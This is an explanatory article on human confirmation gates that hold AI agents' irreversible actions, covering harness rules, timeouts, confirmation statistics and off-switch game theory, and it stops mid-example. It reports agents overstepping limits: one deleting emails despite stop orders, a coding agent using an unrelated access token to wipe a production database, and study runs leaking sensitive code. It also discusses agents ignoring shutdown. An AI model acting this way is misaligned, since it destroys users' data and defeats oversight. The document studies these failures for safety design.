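# Human confirmation gates before irreversible actions by AI agents

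## What is a confirmation gate, and which actions are irreversible?

A confirmation gate is a point where software holds an AI agent's action until a person explicitly approves or refuses it. Developers put these gates before actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data, making payments, releasing software or sending messages.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a typical case, adapted from the company's internal log of incidents with its programming agent, Claude Code. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project's version history, and programmers keep branches both on their own machines and on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, used a search pattern to select some of them and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

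Anthropic defines an agent as an AI model that directs its own processes and use of tools while it works on a task. It plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats. The model produces only text, so to delete a branch it writes a tool call, which is a single request to run a command, edit a file, send a message or use another service. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, receives the tool call and carries it out. With a confirmation gate, the harness first shows the delete command to the user, now the approver, and waits for them to approve or reject it. This is an enforced gate, because the harness (or the service that the agent is acting on) imposes it regardless of the model's output. A trained confirmation exists only because developers trained or told the model to request confirmation first.

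Anthropic's post gives four reasons why an agent might attempt something dangerous. It may be overeager and go further than the user would approve. It may misjudge how far the effects of an action reach, such as by treating a shared branch as its own. It may have read a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions planted in a web page or file to redirect it. Or the model may be pursuing a goal of its own, though Anthropic had not seen this in practice at the time. An approver can refuse a delete command without knowing which of these caused it.

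### Degrees of irreversibility

The harm from deleting the branches would have depended on whether anyone had copies. If a colleague still had a copy of each branch on a laptop, restoring them would take minutes, but otherwise somebody might have to write the code again. An action is therefore irreversible if nobody can undo its effects, or if undoing them would take work or money out of proportion to the task. Judging this requires knowing who, if anyone, can undo the effects, and how much time, work and money they would need.

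*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, whoever acted must already be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The paper sorts actions into five classes on this basis, and the examples below come from its ratings of real tools.

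| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since nothing outside changed | Viewing pending changes to a project |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded state that no outsider has seen | Recording a change in version history |
| R2, compensable | A further action that reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab |
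| R4, irreversible | Nothing will do it | Delivering content to outsiders |

The middle of this scale comes from database theory. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) calls an action reversible if running it and then its inverse leaves the world exactly as it was. A compensable action has no such inverse, but a later step makes the result acceptable, as when a traveller cancels a ticket and pays a fee. *POLAR* (2026), a method for checking agents' tool calls, scores the same gradation from 0 to 1. An action with an inverse scores its full weight *w*, and one that can only be compensated for scores *w*(1 − *l*), where *l* is the weight of the loss. An action that can be undone only within some bound, such as a time limit, scores *w* while the bound holds and zero afterwards. Irreversible actions and external side effects score zero.

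It is often hard to tell an action's class from its name. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into web pages, closed the tab and then reopened it. The tested versions of Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored text in a richer editor. People also classify actions differently. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft ratings, mostly by approving an AI model's suggestions in batches, only 75 matched the original label and 67 were higher. This was one co-author's assisted review, so it gives no error rate, but it shows how much the ratings depend on assumptions about who is watching and who can repair the damage.

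### Four cases

Whether a deletion is irreversible seems to depend on whether there is a backup. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine and sent the delete command directly to Railway's programming interface, which carried it out immediately with no way to undo it. Railway's dashboard would have delayed the same deletion by 48 hours. The customer's backups also appeared to be gone. Railway, which keeps additional offsite copies in case of disasters, recovered the data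 and has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

So the deletion was reversible, but only by the provider and only after more than a day of disruption. In the help-forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, described accidentally wiping the tables of a live business database and asked for the same rescue. Railway could not help, because the command had run inside the database and the provider's safeguards covered only the underlying storage, which was intact. The customer was left trying to rebuild the data from a copy of the raw files and the database's log. Backups can be lost too, since Railway's documentation warns that wiping a storage volume deletes all of that volume's backups. Without any copy, undoing a deletion means doing the work again, which Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised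 AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* put at months for one finished season.

How easily a payment can be reversed depends on the payment method. A cardholder can dispute a card payment, and the card issuer decides whether to reverse it, which can take weeks. Once an ordinary bank transfer has reached the other account, the sender usually has to rely on the recipient to return the money or on the banks to recover it. Zhai and colleagues list a settled financial transaction among their irreversible actions. An agent that pays a bill by transfer takes a quite different risk from one that pays the same bill by card.

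After a deployment, the release of a new version of software to its users, engineers can often put the old version back within minutes, but this does not restore the sales that failed in between or recall the wrong invoices that customers received. Rolling back can also do damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file, a second writer changed a different paragraph, and the harness then restored the saved original. In every trial, the file returned to its starting state and the second writer's work was lost. A procedure that merged the versions kept the later work when the edits were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, it stopped and left the file alone. Removing a database table that the agent had created also erased a row that somebody had added afterwards. Similarly, restoring yesterday's copy of a shop's database after a bad release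 would erase today's orders.

The sources disagree about sent email. Zhai and colleagues class it as compensable, because the sender can follow up with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even where the sender can delete the stored message, because deletion does not make the reader forget. Each view is right about some emails, since a correction almost completely repairs a wrong meeting time but does nothing for a leaked salary list. A gate has to act before anyone knows how the recipient will respond, and software often cannot tell the two kinds of message apart, which is a reason to treat sent email as irreversible by default.

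### Why stopping the agent afterwards is too late

The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so even someone watching the screen would have had only that long to read the command, understand it and find the stop button. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts a slower failure. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. The agent started deleting emails anyway. It carried on after Yue told it to stop from her phone, and she had to run to the computer it was on. Her instruction was a trained confirmation, with no enforced gate to block the deletions.

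A working stop command prevents an agent's next deletion but doesn't undo earlier ones. Zhai and colleagues show formally that if an action has no exact inverse, no algorithm can avoid having to compensate for it once it has run, and if no compensation exists, the user's revised wishes can't be fully satisfied. The proof follows directly from the definitions, but the result still carries some weight because their paper argues for letting users interrupt and redirect agents mid-task. They propose changing the tools by adding ways to undo actions and moving irreversible steps to the end.

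Approving an action also differs from setting permissions beforehand. Someone who writes a permission rule decides about a type of action before any particular one exists. A rule that allows all version-control commands would have let the branch deletion through, and the user would never have seen which branches were on the list. The broadest such permission is auto-approve, a setting that lets actions run without asking a person. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a common arrangement in which the harness first blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, then runs anything on a list of permitted ones, and asks a person about the rest. Some products instead use a permission classifier, an AI model that decides whether an action may run.

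A user can also supervise an agent by watching it work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* bases its scale on five roles a user can take, including approver and observer. These two differ mainly in timing, since an agent waits for an approver but not for an observer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced Claude Code users both auto-approve and interrupt more often, and concluded that good oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters. That standard is reasonable for edits to a file under version control, because a user who notices a problem ten minutes later has lost only ten minutes. For a bank transfer, intervention is fully effective only before the money is sent.

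### How rare irreversible actions are

The same study, published in February 2026, contains the best available estimate of how often agents take irreversible actions. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers of its public API and had Claude classify each call from its context, including the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.

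The 73% is an upper bound on the share of calls with any human involvement, which does not necessarily mean that a person approved the call. When Anthropic's staff checked the classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The estimate fell as tasks became harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones.

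The 0.8% figure also needs careful interpretation. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which Zhai and colleagues would have excluded. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, and because the sample counts calls rather than tasks, long programming jobs with hundreds of small file edits lower the share. Claude also could not tell real actions from simulated ones. Irreversible actions make up a much larger share of what agents are able to do. Waghmare and Sufi catalogued 536 tools, and their draft labels put 115 of them, or 21%, in the irreversible class. Those labels are deliberately cautious, but most of the gap probably exists because agents read and edit far more often than they send or destroy things.

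Irreversible calls are a small share of the total, but Anthropic's sample still contains about 8,000 of them. They cluster in certain kinds of work, so many long tasks contain none and others contain several. If they were spread randomly, a task of 100 tool calls would have a 55% chance of containing at least one.

Because irreversible actions are rare, most requests an approver sees will be harmless. With a gate in front of every tool call, the approver would review about 992 reversible actions for every eight irreversible ones, and most of those eight would be emails or payments that the user wanted. Gating only irreversible actions produces far fewer requests, but harmless ones still outnumber dangerous ones.

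An approver can make two errors: approving a dangerous action or refusing a harmless one. The catch rate of a checker, human or automated, is the share of dangerous actions sent to it that it refuses. A false alarm is a harmless action that a checker stops or that a gate sends for review. An approval rate is little help in estimating catch rates or false alarms. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and that most of the prompts are probably for safe commands. Suppose that five requests in a thousand are dangerous. An approver who judges every request correctly would approve 99.5% of them and have a catch rate of 100%, while one who says yes without reading would approve 100% and have a catch rate of zero.

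Approval fatigue is the decline in an approver's attention as requests accumulate. Rubber-stamping is approving a request without judging it, whatever the cause. It can happen on the first request of the day if the approver is in a hurry or trusts the agent.

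## How is an agent made to stop and wait?

An enforced gate holds a tool call in the harness until a person answers. With a trained confirmation, the model itself has to ask the user, and if it doesn't, the harness runs the call like any other.

### From tool call to answer

In the branch-deletion incident, the model wrote a command to delete branches on a shared server. A harness with a gate checks such a command against its rules before running it. Claude Code has deny rules, which block a call, ask rules, which hold it for a person, and allow rules, which let it run. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness checks them in that order and applies the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. A user who allows all version-control commands can therefore add an ask rule for those that change the shared server. The branch deletion would match both rules, and the user would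 see a prompt.

Agents often join several commands in one line. Claude Code runs such a line without asking only if every part is allowed. If any part matches an ask or deny rule, it holds or blocks the whole line. In its standard manual mode, it also asks when it can't work out what a line contains. This design favours false alarms over missed dangers. However, the rules compare text, so an agent can sometimes start the same program with a command that a rule doesn't match. Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary, and recommends operating-system restrictions where a block must always hold.

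Developers who build their own agents on this software can add a function that asks a person to approve tool calls. In Anthropic's guide, this function is the last of six steps, after the developer's own checking scripts, the deny rules, the ask rules, the session's general permission setting and the allow rules. A call that the general setting or an allow rule has already approved never reaches it. If a developer builds an approval screen for file deletions but also puts the deletion tool on the allowed list, the screen will almost never appear. The software warns about some versions of this mistake but runs the calls anyway.

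Once a call needs a person's approval, the harness has to suspend the run without losing the work so far. LangChain's *Interrupts* explains how LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, does this. The developer places a call to `interrupt` at the point where the agent should stop. LangGraph then saves the state of the run under an identifier and passes the request to the application, which shows it to the approver. If the state is in a database, the approver can answer days later. The application sends the answer back with the same identifier, and LangGraph loads the saved state and returns the answer as the result of the `interrupt` call. The developer's code then takes one path for a yes and another for a no. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes the same pattern in OpenAI's software for building agents, which records a pending approval in place of the action and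 later resumes the same run with the decision.

Resuming an agent after a pause can repeat actions it has already taken. LangGraph restarts the interrupted step from its beginning, so any code before the pause runs again. If that code sent an email, the recipient gets two. Developers have to put irreversible actions after the pause or in a separate step. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes software that logs each call an agent's code completes. After approval, the software reruns the code from the start but takes the results of earlier calls from the log instead of making the calls again.

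A confirmation gate can let a person edit a request as well as approve or reject it. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* describes an assistant that books time off for employees. It can look up an employee's remaining leave without asking, but it needs confirmation to book, change or cancel leave. In the simpler version, the employee sees the request and clicks Confirm or Reject. In the other version, which AWS calls return of control, the agent prepares the request and hands it to the application, which displays it as a form. An employee who notices that the leave starts on a Sunday can correct the date, and the application, not the agent, then submits the request. An edited request needs another check. If the agent has compared a request for three days with a balance of five, and the employee then changes the three to 100, only the leave system can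 catch the error.

If a user refuses an action in Claude Code and adds a comment, the model receives the comment as the reason and continues with the task. A refusal without a comment normally ends the agent's turn. If the user approves an action with a comment, Claude Code runs the action before the model receives the comment. A user who approved the branch deletion with the note "only the local ones" would lose the shared branches before the model read the note. To set a condition before the action runs, the user can refuse and explain the condition in the comment. The prompt can also offer "Yes, and don't ask again", which approves later requests before the user has seen them. For shell commands, this choice saves an allow rule for future sessions in the same project.

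### When nobody answers

By default, LangGraph waits indefinitely for a response. This is safe, since the action doesn't happen, but the task can stall without anyone noticing. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* lists approval without a timeout among common mistakes. It recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default if no one responds in time.

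For an irreversible action, the safe default is nearly always refusal. Someone can usually approve a refused payment the next morning, but a completed payment is harder to withdraw. OpenAI says agents doing authorised cybersecurity work should "fail closed", meaning that the action stays blocked if the review times out or no reviewer is available. Claude Code has a mode for unattended runs that refuses any action that would otherwise prompt for approval. Cloudflare's sample code for expense claims schedules a reminder after four hours and escalation to a manager after 24. In a related example, the workflow stops waiting after seven days and leaves the claim unprocessed.

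Refusal can also cause harm, for example when a tax payment is due at midnight. In such cases, the timeout has to be short enough for a second approver to act before the deadline. Treating silence as consent would remove the gate whenever the approver was asleep or in a meeting, even though it would meet the deadline.

AWS sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions run on their own, medium-risk ones run but the system keeps an operator informed, and high-risk or irreversible ones wait for explicit approval. Only the last tier has a confirmation gate, because informing an operator doesn't pause the action. AWS recommends enforcing the tiers at a gateway between the agent and its tools, where the agent's reasoning can't change them. It also recommends logging who made each decision, when and why.

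### Confirmation by training

Rules are harder to write for an agent that uses a web browser as a person would. Its tool calls are clicks and keystrokes, and a click on "Send" may look much like a click on "Next page" to the harness. OpenAI released one such agent, Operator, as a research preview in January 2025. The company trained the model to ask the user before finalising anything that affected the outside world, such as a purchase or an email.

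OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report released with Operator, first measured how often the model made mistakes without safeguards. On 100 prompts that resembled expected uses, such as shopping and managing email, the model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes, but the other five were irreversible to some degree or possibly severe. In those five, the model sent an email to the wrong recipient, twice removed email labels in bulk, set a medication reminder for the wrong date and ordered the wrong food. With only 100 prompts, the true rate of such serious errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

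OpenAI then tested the trained model on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. On average, it asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. This figure is recall, which doesn't penalize unnecessary requests, so a model that asked before every click would score 100%.

The card attributes most of a roughly 90% reduction in the risk from model mistakes to confirmations. It gives no data on how users responded to them, so it doesn't show how many mistakes users caught. A confirmation prevents a mistake only if the model asks and the user notices the problem and refuses. If the model asks about 92% of mistaken actions and users catch a share *c* of those, confirmations prevent 0.92 × *c* of the mistakes. A 90% reduction from confirmations alone would require *c* to be about 98%. If users caught half, the reduction would be 46%. The card's other safeguards, such as refusing banking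 transactions outright, may account for part of the 90%, but reaching that figure still seems to require users who almost never miss a mistake.

OpenAI repeated the confirmation test on two later agents. In May 2025 it replaced the model behind Operator with one based on its o3 reasoning model. OpenAI (2025) reported that the new version had a confirmation rate of 94% and asked for confirmation before every financial transaction in the test. Two months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covered a successor that could also run code and access a user's files, and gave new figures for both versions of Operator.

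| Agent | Confirmation recall at launch | Recall in the July 2025 card |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, based on GPT-4o | 92% | 90.8% |
| Operator, based on o3 | 94% | 92.1% |
| ChatGPT agent | 91.0% | 91.0% |

Both older agents scored lower in July than at launch, so a difference of one or two points between models probably means little. OpenAI also considers 91.0% an underestimate, because many of the counted failures were not real. The ChatGPT agent did much better on critical actions, asking before 100.0% of financial transactions, 100.0% of permission changes and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. This suggests that most of its misses involved less serious actions. The card omits the number of cases behind these percentages, which matters because an agent that asks in 100 tests out of 100 could still miss up to about 3% of real cases.

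In 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* and its card for GPT-5.6 still treated confirmation as a separate safety topic. OpenAI reports that its later model GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions in realistic browsing and office settings, including making unauthorised transactions and causing data loss. That result measures how often a model takes harmful actions, not how often it asks first, so it can't be compared with the 91%.

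Developers can also change when a model asks for confirmation by writing a custom policy into its instructions, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*. A shop could tell its purchasing agent to ask only about purchases above a certain price. This is convenient, but the policy works only as well as the model follows it. In Claude Code, by contrast, written instructions influence what the model attempts but not what the harness permits.

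### Watch mode

Operator and the ChatGPT agent also had a safeguard, which OpenAI called watch mode, that did not depend on the model requesting confirmation. On certain sensitive websites, such as email services, OpenAI's software paused Operator whenever the user became inactive or left the page, and the user could resume the task after returning. In the ChatGPT agent, watch mode came on when the agent used its visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a logged-in bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the task.

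Watch mode enforces a pause when the user leaves the page, regardless of what the agent is about to do. While the user stays, the agent can send an email without approval, unless its training leads it to ask. Watch mode therefore lets the user observe actions without requiring their approval, which is little help when a single click sends a message immediately.

Operator also paused automatically when a separate AI model monitoring the screen suspected a prompt injection. The user then decided whether to continue. In OpenAI's tests, this monitor missed one of 77 attempted injections and stopped the agent on 46 of 13,704 harmless screens.

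### Two incidents

In both the OpenClaw and PocketOS incidents, an agent did not follow written instructions. Retellings differ on the details, so the accounts of the two people affected are the best guide to which safeguards existed.

Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, reproduces Summer Yue's posts about the deleted emails. She jokingly summarized her instruction to OpenClaw as "confirm before acting", and news reports repeated it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reported that hundreds of emails were lost and that she had explicitly told the agent to request permission before any action. Her actual message asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete and ended "don't action until I tell you to".

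This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the harness shortens the earlier conversation to fit within the text the model can process at once. According to Yue, compaction dropped the instruction. Her screenshot shows that she sent four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, one asking what was going on and three telling the agent to stop, while it kept issuing commands to put old emails in the trash.

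So the only gate was a sentence in the conversation, and it failed when the harness condensed that conversation. The orders to stop were also just text for the model to read, and they did not halt the program running its commands. SmarterArticles reports that when Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it. That seems to contradict her explanation, but the reply is weak evidence of what was in the model's context during the deletions, because her question had reminded it of the instruction. An enforced gate would have worked whether or not the model still had the instruction, because a rule in the harness's settings isn't part of the conversation and compaction can't remove it.

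At the time of the PocketOS deletion, the company's founder, Jer Crane, was using the programming tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, which quotes Crane's post at length, recounts that the agent tried to solve a problem by deleting a storage volume and creating it again. To do so, it searched for an access token, a kind of password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane did not know that it also gave full control of the company's account through Railway's programming interface, including the power to delete volumes. Crane says Railway gave no warning of this when the company created the token.

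gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026) reproduces the command that the agent sent to Railway and notes that the interface had no confirmation step and did not restrict the token to one environment, such as a test system. Railway's 48-hour delay then covered only deletions made in the dashboard.

The agent also had written safety rules. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane calls the agent's response to the deletion a written confession, and a copy of the post on a FreeBSD forum adds that the agent listed the specific rules it had broken. A model's later explanation is poor evidence of why it acted, but the list suggests that the rules were still available to it. If so, this failure differed from OpenClaw's because the agent still had the rules when it broke them.

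An enforced gate in the programming tool could have helped only if it had detected the deletion. The agent used a general-purpose command for sending web requests, and the request identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, so a user who saw it might not have realised that it referred to the live database. Railway could tell that any such request would delete a volume, whichever tool had sent it. A gate at the service would therefore have covered the dashboard, the programming interface and any other route. Keeping the token away from the agent would have prevented this deletion without asking anyone for confirmation.

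### How often agents exceed their authority

In October 2026, *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues) measured how often trained restraint fails, which two incidents can't show. The researchers, mostly at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University, collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond its user's instructions. They expanded these into 286 tasks and ran each one with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs in a simulated environment. They deliberately left the forbidden action technically possible, so the results show what agents do without an enforced gate.

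Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and harness to 26.6% for the worst. In one task, the user allowed the agent to consult a programming forum about an error. The agent used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, and then reported the correct fix. A test that measured only task completion would have counted this run as a success, even though the disclosure could not be undone.

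Agents overstepped at nearly the same rate overall with low reasoning effort (19.3%) as with high effort (19.1%). In 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the kind of pressure on the agent, they overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when the task contained a malicious instruction (17.6%).

The agents could also ask a simulated user, who refused any proposal that went beyond the task. They asked before completing the task in 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 asked most often (45.6%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often (8.3%). These figures are not comparable with OpenAI's recall, because the agents could finish every task properly without asking. The agents exceeded the user's authority in 14.0% of runs with a question and 21.6% of runs without one. So about three quarters of the runs where they exceeded it contained no earlier question.

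After adjusting for model, harness, effort and type of task, the researchers still found that the odds of overstepping were about 40% lower in runs where the agent asked. This doesn't prove that asking caused the difference, since agents may ask more often when a boundary is easy to see. Agents also overstepped in one in seven of the runs where they asked, even though the simulated user never approved a forbidden action. An agent can ask about one step and take another without asking, whereas an enforced gate holds every call that matches its rules.

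The researchers built the tasks around situations where agents had already made mistakes, so the 19.2% is not a rate for everyday use. It is also not a rate of irreversible mistakes, because agents also overstepped in tasks where doing so caused no direct harm, and these accounted for 36.6% of the cases.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 of them (71%) let users approve or reject individual operations as the agent worked. Sixteen let users limit which files, services or networks the agent could reach, and 14 let them write policies for it. The survey didn't measure how many users leave these controls on, so the share of agents that actually wait for approval may be much lower. Some of the written policies are formal rules that software can enforce, but most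 in production are plain-language files that the model reads and is supposed to follow, so they have the same weakness as Yue's instruction to OpenClaw.

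## When is it worth asking a person?

Developers have to decide which actions a gate should hold for approval. Each request takes up the approver's time, and the approver may refuse a good action, so asking is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents outweighs the time spent and the good actions refused.

### The cost rule

Suppose an agent proposes an action that is harmful with probability *p*. A harmful action causes a loss *L*, a good one brings a benefit *B*, and doing nothing is worth zero. Acting without asking is then worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL* on average.

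An approver with a catch rate of *d* prevents an expected loss of *pdL*. However, the interruption costs *c* whatever the answer, and if the approver wrongly refuses a share *f* of good actions, the user loses (1 − *p*)*fB*. Asking is therefore better than acting if

*p* · *d* · *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) · *f* · *B*

The table gives the value of each choice when *B* is 1, *L* is 20 and the approver never refuses a good action. It leaves out the burden of interrupting the approver. The weak approver catches 13.6% of harmful actions, a rate taken from a study in the next section.

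| Choice | 10% chance of harm | 1% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | −1.1 | 0.79 |
| Refuse without asking | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a perfect approver | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Ask the weak approver | −0.83 | 0.817 |

At a 10% chance of harm, an agent with nobody to ask should do nothing. A perfect approver makes the proposal worth 0.9 by allowing the good actions and stopping the harmful ones. With the weak approver, asking is slightly better than acting but much worse than refusing. At this level of risk, asking is better than refusing only if the approver catches more than 55% of harmful actions. A gate can therefore do harm if a developer relies on it to permit actions they would otherwise have blocked.

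At a 1% chance of harm, the weak approver adds only 0.027 to the value of acting. If a good action saves the user ten minutes, that gain is worth about 16 seconds, which the user could easily spend reading the request and getting back to work. The gain would also disappear if the approver wrongly refused one good action in 36.

Suppose instead that each question takes 30 seconds, or 0.05 on the same scale. With a perfect approver, asking is best when the chance of harm is between 0.25% and 95%. With the weak approver, the range shrinks to between 1.8% and 5.2%. Below that range, the agent should act without asking, and above it, the harness should block the action. These figures are based on a fixed catch rate, but approval fatigue, covered in a later section, may lower it.

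### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analysed a similar choice from the agent's side to find out when an AI system would let a person switch it off. In their game, a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, which amounts to asking for confirmation. If it waits, the person either lets it proceed or switches it off.

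The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure of the action's value to the person, *U*. The person knows *U*, and switching off is worth zero. Without asking, the robot can get the larger of *E*[*U*], the average value of acting, and zero. If it asks a rational person, who approves exactly when *U* is not negative, it gets *U* when the action is good and zero when it is bad. The gain from asking is

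Δ = *E*[max(*U*, 0)] − max(*E*[*U*], 0)

This gain is never negative. *max*(*U*, 0) is always at least as large as both *U* and zero, so its average is at least as large as both *E*[*U*] and zero. The gain is zero if the robot is already certain that the action is not harmful, or certain that it is not beneficial, because the answer then can't improve its decision. If both good and bad outcomes are possible, the gain is positive, even if the robot is highly confident.

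*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a co-author of the original paper. An assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user, and the hotel's value to the user is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, the user approves 60% of the time, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking without asking.

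The same formula reproduces the perfect approver's results in the table. When an action is worth either *B* or −*L*, the gain from asking is the smaller of (1 − *p*)*B* and *pL*. The gain is 0.9 over refusing when the chance of harm is 10%, and 0.2 over acting when it is 1%.

### What human error changes

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allowed the person to have different error rates for good and bad actions. In the notation of the cost rule, their value for asking is (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*B* − *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, which is the same as here except that it has no interruption cost. (The printed theorem has a slip in the loss term, but the proof has the right version.)

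Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a person who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. This person approves an action with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*U*/*β*)). When *β* is close to zero, the person is almost always right, and when it is very large, the answer is close to a coin toss. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the gain from asking becomes

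Δ = *σ*² · *E*[*π*′] − |*μ*| · Pr(*C*)

Here *π*′ is the rate at which the chance of approval rises with the value of the action, and Pr(*C*) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the person's ability to tell good actions from bad ones. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the person overruled it at random.

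The formula also covers rubber-stamping. If the approver says yes to everything, *π*′ is zero. When the robot already favours acting, the approver never overrules it, so asking gains nothing and adds an interruption. When the robot would otherwise have refused, asking makes the expected outcome worse, because the approver allows an action with a negative expected value.

A robot that is certain of *U* should defer only to a person who is always right. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem either, because it would ask more often but accomplish less, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

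### Objections and replies

Neth objects that even a small error rate can remove the incentive to ask. In a second hotel example, the possible values run from −10 to 90, so the assistant is 90% sure that the user will like the hotel. Booking immediately is worth 40 and asking a perfect user is worth 40.5. If the user answers wrongly more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better by booking without asking.

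Under the cost rule, the threshold is so low because a good booking is worth 45 on average and a bad one loses only 5. Nearly all the damage from errors therefore comes from wrongly refusing good bookings. With irreversible actions, the possible loss is often larger than the benefit. If the benefit is 1, the loss is 20 and the chance of harm is 1%, asking is better than acting unless the approver is wrong more than about 17% of the time. Neth's example is therefore a stronger argument against confirming hotel bookings than against confirming database deletions.

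One reply to Neth is that an agent shouldn't defer to someone who is probably wrong. Neth answers that refusing to defer is acceptable only if the agent's initial beliefs are reasonable, and specifying those beliefs may be as hard as specifying the right goal. If the agent is wrongly confident about a permanent change to the environment, a single failure to ask could be catastrophic.

Carey (2017) makes a related objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes the off-switch game. In Carey's example, there is a 10% chance that programmers made a sign error in the formula the agent uses to score outcomes. In half of those cases the agent takes a disastrous action with a loss of 50, which averages to a loss of 2.5 across all cases. Nothing in the game is worth more than 2, so the person can't get a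 positive expected value whatever they order. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty agent calculates that it should ignore the command.

If the programmers instead hard-code obedience to the shutdown command, the person can order a safe action and then a shutdown. This is worth 1 when the agent works properly and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. Carey concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". This is also a good argument for enforced gates. But when Carey let the faulty agent bypass the button, the expected value became negative again. The PocketOS deletion had a similar weakness, since Railway's delay covered its dashboard but not its programming interface.

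Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that when people make mistakes, a robot with an accurate model of their preferences can do better than one that follows every order. But if the model leaves out something people care about, the robot obeys less often than it should. They recommend that designers err on the side of obedience for now.

An agent may also stop being uncertain about what people want. *Updated deference* describes an agent that learns all it can about people's wishes by observing them and then has no reason to defer. That may be harmless if it has learned correctly, but otherwise it will treat a person's refusal as a mistake.

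The original result also assumes that the person knows everything the agent does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an agent has some code for deleting files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the agent knows whether the code was written for the old version or the new one. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

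| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

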